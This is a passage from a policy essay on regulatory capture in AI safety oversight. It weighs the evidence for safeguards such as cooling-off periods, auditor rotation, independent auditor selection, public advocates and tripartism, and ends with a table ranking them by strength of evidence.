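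Auditors can become lenient without thinking about the next contract. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that AI auditors were already speaking at the same events as people from the industry, and thought this probably had some indirect influence. A small group of auditors who see the same safety staff every year may come to regard a company's usual practice as the standard. They could then approve each small departure from it, as NASA's engineers did with the O-rings.

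### The charge that strict rules protect insiders

Critics of AI regulation fear the opposite, that large developers will use safety rules to burden smaller competitors. *Law Proofing the Future* gives three reasons to think AI regulation is especially prone to capture: the technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than officials do, and a few companies have most of the resources. Officials who realise they know too little ask these companies for advice, even though the companies have an interest in the answer.

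Wei and colleagues' interviewees were much more worried about weak rules than about companies using AI policy to affect competition. Only three discussed the second concern, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One said that barriers to entry made little difference when training a model could cost a billion dollars. The other thought that AI developers had not yet made enough money from their products to try to shut out rivals, which was plausible in early 2024 but is no longer true. A former congressional staffer said that a large company might, more subtly, ask lawmakers to require what it already does, so that competitors have to catch up while its own costs hardly change.

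So far, the main state laws have reduced this danger by applying their heaviest duties only to large developers, which in California and New York means those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A compliance bill of $5 million a year would still be about 1% of revenue for a company just over that threshold, compared with 0.01% for one with revenue of $50 billion. The companies most at risk are therefore medium-sized developers trying to catch up with the leaders, rather than the start-ups usually cited in the argument.

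Much of the industry's political money has gone towards lighter regulation. Birhane and colleagues mention a political fund that has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to industry. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. This spending counts against the view that the leading companies want strict rules, although a company can oppose regulation in general and still prefer a version that hurts its rivals. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some accusations of capture, because the companies making them would benefit from having no rules.

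#### Influence from safety advocates

People who worry about AI risks also try to influence policy and public debate, and some have wealthy donors. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) describes a fellowship programme run by the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays journalists to work at news organisations for several months. One fellow wrote an NBC News story about OpenAI's legal threats against nonprofits that had criticised it. OpenAI complained to NBC about who had paid the journalist, not about the reporting. Both donors concerned about AI risk and technology companies have also supported fellows in congressional offices.

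The AI safety research community can distort a guardian body's judgement, although its influence does not count as capture under the definition used for industry, because it pulls the body away from the companies it oversees. Many evaluators, government testers and charitable funders come from this small community, which has its own friendships and its own ideas about who deserves respect, so Kwak's mechanisms should work there too. An official who trusted the community's forecasts because of who made them would have no better grounds for doing so than one who trusted a bank's forecasts for the same reason.

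#### Evidence for and against each charge

To show that companies weakened a rule, an investigator would need successive drafts, records of who asked for each change, and an account of why officials agreed. Suppose a draft gives companies three days to report an accident and the final version gives them 30. If developers asked for 30 days and nobody else did, the change would be suspicious. It would be less suspicious if government security experts had also advised that three days was too short to find out what had happened. The investigator would then have to ask whether the longer deadline made the public less safe.

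The accusation that large developers wanted strict rules to shut out rivals needs different evidence. It would have to show that they asked for the requirement, or for an exemption from it, and that smaller companies left the market as a result, rather than because they couldn't afford enough computing power. The case would be stronger if the requirement did little for safety.

Officials may accept weaker evidence from safety advocates who share their fears. An agency could test for this by adapting the experiment with two banks' names, putting a developer's name on some copies of a risk assessment and a safety group's name on the others. If officials judged the developer's copies more favourably, that would point to cultural capture. More favourable judgments of the safety group's copies would point to the same problem with advocates.

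## Safeguards against capture and the evidence for them

Moss and Carpenter describe capture as treatable. They think many American agencies already resist the worst of it through protections such as court review and public comment on draft rules. But they say research on preventing it is at an early stage. Most measured effects come from studies of electricity prices, finance and state politics. Hardly any study has checked whether a safeguard prevented accidents, and there seem to be no measurements yet from bodies that oversee AI.

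### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period limits the work a guardian body's members can take after they leave. If an official has to wait a year or two before lobbying her old colleagues, her contacts become less valuable. A firm then has less reason to hire her, so she has less reason to please it while in office.

By December 2025, forty American states had restricted what public officials could do after leaving office. In *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection*, Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2026) compared legislators in states with and without such laws. The laws cut the share of departing legislators who registered as lobbyists within a year from 6.1% to about 2.2%, and the share who registered within two years from 9.4% to about 4%. Some who did not register within two years may have become lobbyists later.

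Revolving-door laws protect the public only if they also change the decisions officials make while in office. Law and Long (2012), in *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?*, looked for such a change in electricity prices, which state commissions regulate. For four years after a state passed a revolving-door law, industrial customers paid 5 to 9% less than expected, but then the difference disappeared. Prices for households and commercial customers did not change significantly. Even the temporary effect may be smaller than it looks, because the same regression shows industrial prices already 3 to 4% lower than expected in each of the five years before the laws. Those earlier differences could be due to chance.

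The evidence from municipal bonds is more encouraging. Brancaccio and Kang, as summarised by Fisman and colleagues, found that bonds became simpler after states restricted what jobs the officials who issued them could take later. Complicated bonds tend to suit the banks that sell them, so this suggests that the banks had lost some influence.

#### The federal ban

Senior US federal officials paid above a threshold, $172,400 in 2021, may not contact their former agency on anyone else's behalf for a year after leaving. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, found that employees at 33 agencies clustered just below the threshold. They estimate that about half the staff at these agencies would give up pay, $6,400 on average, to avoid the ban. Wirsching, in *Sorting for K Street*, found similar behaviour among congressional staff, whose ban also depends on pay.

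The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was exempt from the federal ban until 2014. After the exemption ended, SEC enforcement lawyers with salaries just above the threshold became more active than those just below it and filed more contested cases. Kalmenovitz and colleagues conclude that the prospect of a private job had been making lawyers lenient.

This finding and deHaan and colleagues' more favourable ones about SEC lawyers may both be right, because a lawyer might bring fewer cases and still fight hard in the ones she brings. DeHaan and colleagues studied only cases already filed, whereas Kalmenovitz and colleagues could see how much enforcement work each lawyer took on. A weakness of the newer comparison is that 94% of the lawyers near the threshold after 2014 were below it. The few who let their pay rise above it may have cared little about private jobs, and might have been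 strict anyway.

Lengthening the ban would probably achieve little. In a model that Kalmenovitz and colleagues fitted to their data, a two-year ban reduces leniency by only 0.5%, partly because officials give up more pay to escape it. An earlier draft put the reduction at 2%, according to Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023). Doubling the chance of catching lenient officials halves leniency in the model, but reduces the supply of people willing to work for the government by 4.1%, according to *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023).

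The halving follows almost directly from an assumption about what leniency costs an official. In simplified form, she chooses an amount of leniency, l, to maximise

b × l − ½ × γ × l²

In this model, b is how much each unit of leniency adds to a guardian's career prospects, and γ reflects how likely she is to be caught. Her best level of leniency is l = b ÷ γ, so doubling γ halves l. It is reasonable to expect closer checks to work better than longer bans, but the halving follows from the formula, and nobody has observed an effect of that size.

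#### Recruitment

Critics of cooling-off periods worry that they deter good candidates. In the states that Fisman and colleagues studied, the number of new candidates for the legislature fell by about 15%, and moderates were more likely to be put off than people with strong ideological views. But *Jumping Without Parachutes* (Gamalerio and Trombetta, 2025) suggests that such laws mainly deter less qualified politicians, who rely more on political connections to find their next job.

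Evidence on regulators is thinner. *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011) found that commissioners in states with revolving door laws had less expertise. Law and Long's later study of 97 commissioners found that those barred from working on their old cases after leaving served about three years less than others, perhaps because each case they decided ruled out more future work. However, POGO's *SEC Finally Finalizes Revolving Door Rule* reports that the SEC gave up its exemption from revolving door restrictions after deciding that it no longer had undue difficulty finding qualified staff.

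An AI safety committee could write a cooling-off period into its members' terms of appointment. A one-year ban on working for the company would have delayed Cuéllar's move from Anthropic's trust to its management. Most part-time trustees would lose little because they have other careers. A government tester would lose much more, because the companies she tests are the employers that most value her skills. A regulator might have to pay her during the wait, and it should base the ban on her duties, since officials can avoid a ban based on salary by turning down a raise.

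The ban need not cover every job. The CLS Blue Sky Blog recommends that restrictions depend on both the agency and the person's new role. A former tester could be allowed to do safety research for a developer but not to handle its dealings with her old agency. The rule would also have to cover behind-the-scenes advice, which the federal ban on contact allows.

### Choosing, paying and rotating auditors

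The strongest evidence for any safeguard comes from the Gujarat experiment and the Italian reform, both of which took the choice of auditor away from those being audited.

To copy this, an AI safety committee would need its own budget to hire outside evaluators and renew their contracts without asking the company's managers. A regulator could collect a fee from every developer, assign the evaluators itself and have a second team repeat some of the tests. This would probably cost more than letting developers choose their own evaluators, as it did in Gujarat. With only three qualified evaluators, assigning them at random would make little difference, but the regulator could still prevent a developer from picking the most lenient one.

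Rotation limits how long overseers work with the same people. In a laboratory bribery experiment that Klaus Abbink published in 2004, bribes were smaller and caused fewer bad decisions when officials met a new partner every round. But rotation did not keep auditors honest in Gujarat, where they could serve the same plant for only three years. The next auditor also depended on the plant for work and so had the same incentive to please it.

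Rotation also means losing experience. Fremeth and Holburn (2010), in *Information Asymmetries and Regulatory Decision Costs*, studied American electricity rates from 1980 to 2000. When a commission's members had served 2.8 years longer than average, it was 2.3 percentage points less likely to raise a utility's rates in a given year and 1.9 points more likely to cut them. The second difference is large, since commissions cut a utility's rates in only about 6% of years. These results are the opposite of what one would expect if long service generally made commissioners friendlier to utilities, though other differences between experienced and inexperienced commissions might explain them.

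A regulator could try to get some of the benefit of rotation without losing its experts by assigning two testers to each AI developer and replacing one every year. A newcomer would then always work with someone who knows the company's systems. A committee that oversees a single company cannot rotate its members in this way, but it could give them long, staggered, non-renewable terms so that nobody has to worry about being reappointed. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, serve short, renewable terms.

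### Technical staff and raw information

A regulator that lacks information may side with industry even if its members are strict. Fremeth and Holburn point out that American regulators have to support their decisions with evidence. When a company submits a well-documented request, an agency with few analysts will struggle to find grounds for refusing it. If the agency wants to make a change of its own, it has to gather the evidence itself.

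In their data, commissions with more staff relative to the state's population were somewhat more likely to cut rates, but they granted about as many increases as other commissions. Commissions also seemed to learn from other regulators. They were about 5 percentage points less likely to raise rates for a nuclear utility that the federal nuclear regulator had recently fined.

Cuéllar, who later joined and then left Anthropic's trust, studied why some American agencies are more independent than others. He compared three public health agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration, with the federal firearms bureau, which had been much less independent of gun dealers. According to Moss and Carpenter, he concluded that the health agencies benefited from building their own scientific expertise. But he compared only four agencies, and they differ in many other ways. Gun dealers' political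 allies, for example, might have weakened the firearms bureau however good its scientists were.

An AI safety committee would need a few engineers who reported to it, and direct access to test results, monitoring logs and the employees who produced them. Engineers without that access would be in the position of the FAA's experts, who never heard what Boeing's representatives knew about MCAS. A regulator would need a legal right to the same material, as the European Commission now has. The main cost is salaries, because a regulator would have to compete with AI companies for the same few experts.

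### Separating safety from promotion

Separating safety oversight from the work of promoting an industry or raising revenue is meant to stop a guardian body from losing money or status when it says no. The evidence that this works comes mostly from case histories. NASA's experience suggests that formal separation achieves little if managers still control the safety staff's budget. The break-up of the offshore drilling regulator changed less than its supporters had hoped.

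In theory, dividing oversight among several bodies could either reduce capture or make it worse. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argued that dividing information between regulators makes secret deals harder, because a firm has to win over more than one of them. But Nolan McCarty's work on complex industries suggests that if regulators fail because they lack expertise, splitting them up could leave each one weaker and more dependent on the industry.

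A modest separation may be the most useful for AI companies. The committee, rather than the product teams, could control the budgets and promotions of the staff who test models for danger. Those staff could still work beside the engineers, as Naval Reactors' staff do. Governments face a similar choice. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. Moving it out would remove that conflict of interest, but might reduce the companies' voluntary cooperation with it.

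### Published reasons and dissents

Publishing reasons helps outsiders notice when a guardian body's dependence has affected a decision, though it does not make the body less dependent. It also gives them more to check than disclosure of a member's interests does. If a committee publishes its reasons for letting a plant restart, an independent engineer can look for mistakes in them.

Courts can make published reasons more effective. Elizabeth Magill, whose work Moss and Carpenter discuss, argues that judges are good at spotting decisions with little evidence behind them and are harder to capture than regulators. But a court can act only after an agency has made a decision and someone with the right to sue has sued. A captured safety body may cause most of its harm by doing nothing. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz therefore want the White House office that reviews new regulations to also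 examine agencies' failures to act.

Publishing what individual committee members say may have mixed effects. In 1993, members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee learned that the Fed had kept transcripts of their meetings, and it later decided to publish them with a five-year delay. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) found that newer members then came better prepared but became more reluctant to disagree. An AI safety committee could reduce this problem by publishing its decisions, votes and written dissents while keeping its discussions private. OpenAI's committee could start by saying when and why the two delays its chair mentioned in court happened. A regulator could publish its reasons for closing an investigation as well as for imposing a fine.

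### Tripartism

Several of these safeguards make it harder for a regulator and a firm to cooperate. In *Tripartism* (1991), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite saw this as a serious loss. A firm is more willing to admit a problem to an inspector it trusts, and an inspector who knows the firm can accept a sensible repair in place of a fine. But trust and capture both develop when the same people deal with each other repeatedly and have some discretion, so rotating inspectors or limiting their discretion discourages both.

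In their 1992 book, *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed leaving the relationship between regulator and firm in place and adding a public-interest group to watch it. The group could be a union at a dangerous plant or an association of nearby residents. It would see all the information the regulator has, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and be able to take the firm to court just as the regulator can.

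Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm would save 100 by hiding a hazard and would have to pay the inspector 60 to keep quiet. If only the inspector knows about the hazard, the firm gains 40. If a group with the same information also wants 60, the firm would have to pay 120, which is more than it would save. But if the group would accept 20, the firm would pay 80 in total and still gain 20.

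So the proposal depends on the group being hard to capture. Ayres and Braithwaite propose making its position contestable. If its leaders become too close to the firm, the group's members can vote them out, or a rival group can expose them and take over the seat. The firm would then have to win over every group that could plausibly replace the current one.

This answer is more convincing for economic capture than for cultural capture. Rivals can expose a payment, but if all the qualified groups recruit from the same small profession, a new group may share the old one's assumptions. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects more broadly that Ayres and Braithwaite do not take the subtle influence of interest groups seriously enough. A group could also abuse its position by blocking a reasonable settlement to attract donors.

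Ayres and Braithwaite also concluded that some capture is desirable. For example, an inspector might ignore a missing form if the firm agrees to install a better valve than the law requires. She has not enforced the rule, but people near the plant are safer. By Carpenter and Moss's definition, this would not be capture, because the public has gained.

No AI company or regulator has adopted all of this. Transluce sends its unredacted report to OpenAI's safety committee, but Transluce has no part in the committee's decisions and no right to sue. The committee could also give an outside group a nonvoting seat and all the documents that committee members receive. A regulator would need a law that let approved groups see confidential test results and ask a court to enforce the rules. Secrecy would make it harder to challenge a group for its seat. Some results would help people misuse a model,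 so only a few of the group's staff could see them. The group's ordinary members and its rivals would then have little basis for judging whether it was doing its job.

### Consumer advocates and appointed critics

American states have tried something close to tripartism in regulating electricity. Holburn and Vanden Bergh (2006) count 31 states that created a consumer advocate in the 25 years after 1970. A consumer advocate is an independent public office with the money and legal authority to represent customers before the commission that sets rates.

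These offices seem to make a difference. *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2014) examined rate reviews from 1980 to 2007. In states with an advocate, commissions allowed utilities a return on shareholders' money 0.45 percentage points lower. This reduced an average utility's operating income by $7.9 million a year, or 3.7%. Households also paid less relative to other customers. In their earlier study, Fremeth and Holburn found that having an advocate was associated with a 10-point lower chance of a rate increase in any year, but had no clear effect on rate cuts. Advocates may therefore be better at stopping a company's proposals than at getting a regulator to start something new.

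Holburn and Vanden Bergh's *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions* found that politics predicted the creation of these offices better than economic conditions did. The later studies control for lasting differences between states, but a legislature that creates an advocate may also want tougher commissioners. Lower returns may also harm the public, because a utility that is short of money might spend less on maintenance.

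A public advocate for AI safety would need technical staff, access to developers' test results and the right to challenge a regulator's decisions. Developers could fund the advocate through a compulsory levy that they did not control. *Consumer Advocacy in Ontario's Energy Sector* describes a similar arrangement, in which the energy regulator pays consumer groups' costs with money it collects from utilities. The advocate would probably be most useful when a company asked the regulator to relax a rule.

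A company committee could more easily appoint one of its own members to argue against each release, like the devil's advocates Kwak recommends inside agencies. But in experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups came up with more and better ideas when someone sincerely disagreed than when someone was only playing the part. A committee would probably do better to recruit a member who is sincerely worried, and to replace her with someone equally worried when she leaves.

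### Contact and independence

Overseers who have contact with an industry learn how it works, but may also come to see risks as the industry does. Those who avoid contact may stay independent but fail to understand the industry. Reiss (2012) argues that researchers should stop calling regulators captured and find out when close relationships help or harm the public.

Studies of regulators who have also worked in the private sector have found both stricter and weaker oversight. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) found that senior federal regulators who had moved between government and the private sector enforced more strictly than their colleagues and managed more complex rules. But *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a study of more than 250 SEC accountants who checked companies' filings. These accountants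 were less likely to flag errors when their own former accounting firm had audited the company.

Both findings can be true, because someone from industry may be strict in general and still be lenient with old colleagues. If so, keeping her off cases that involve her former employer would make more sense than refusing to hire her. But the SEC accountants were lenient towards their old firms' clients, so a rule that covered only the former employer would not have applied to those cases. McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* adds that the usual restriction of one or two years may be too short.

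The benefit of contact depends on how much more an insider notices and how much less she reports. Suppose an insider notices 80% of serious hazards and reports 70% of those, while an outsider notices 40% and reports 95%. The insider then reports 56% of serious hazards (0.8 × 0.7) and the outsider 38% (0.4 × 0.95). If closer ties reduced the insider's reporting rate to 45%, her total would fall to 36% and the outsider would be the better choice. These figures are invented, and no study has measured both rates for the same guardian body.

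An insider and an outsider could report more hazards together than either would alone. If the insider noticed 80% of the hazards and told the outsider about all of them, and the outsider chose to report 95% of those, they would report 76% of the hazards. But this depends on the insider mentioning hazards she would rather overlook, so the outsider also needs access to the raw information and enough training to question her.

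AI has so few employers that barring people from assessing companies where they have old ties would exclude many qualified testers. A tester who had worked at two of five leading developers could assess only the other three, and she might be barred from those too if friends had moved there. A regulator could instead let her explain how her old company's systems work while someone else writes the conclusions. A company's safety committee could divide the work similarly between members who know the company well and members who have never worked in the industry, as long as the second group has its own technical advisers.

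### Safeguards ranked by strength of evidence

The table ranks the safeguards by how well researchers have tested them, starting with the best tested. Safeguards near the bottom have poor evidence but might still work well. "Untested" means that no AI body is known to have tried the safeguard in the form described here.

| Safeguard | Best evidence | Main cost or limit | Use in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
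| Independent selection and pay of auditors | Randomised experiment in Gujarat; reform in Italy | Higher fees; needs enough qualified auditors | Untested |
| Cooling-off periods | Comparisons of states before and after new laws; clear effect on job moves, mixed effect on decisions | May deter recruits; officials avoid bans based on pay | Federal ban covers some US officials; effect on AI oversight unknown |
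| Public advocates | Long-run data on electricity rates in many states | States did not adopt them at random; results concern prices | Untested |
| Own technical staff and raw information | Data on electricity commissions; disaster inquiries | High salaries; experts come from the industry | In partial use; effect unknown |
| Rotation | Laboratory bribery game; failure of a three-year limit in Gujarat | Loss of experience | Untested |
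| Published reasons and dissents | Study of Federal Reserve transcripts | Members may disagree less openly | In partial use; effect unknown |
| Appointed devil's advocates | Laboratory experiments that favour sincere dissent | Colleagues may ignore a critic who is playing a part | Untested |
| Separation of safety from promotion or revenue | Case histories, with mixed results | Loss of contact and shared knowledge | In partial use; effect unknown |
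| Full tripartism | Theory; indirect support from consumer advocates | Secrecy; the group may be captured too | Untested |
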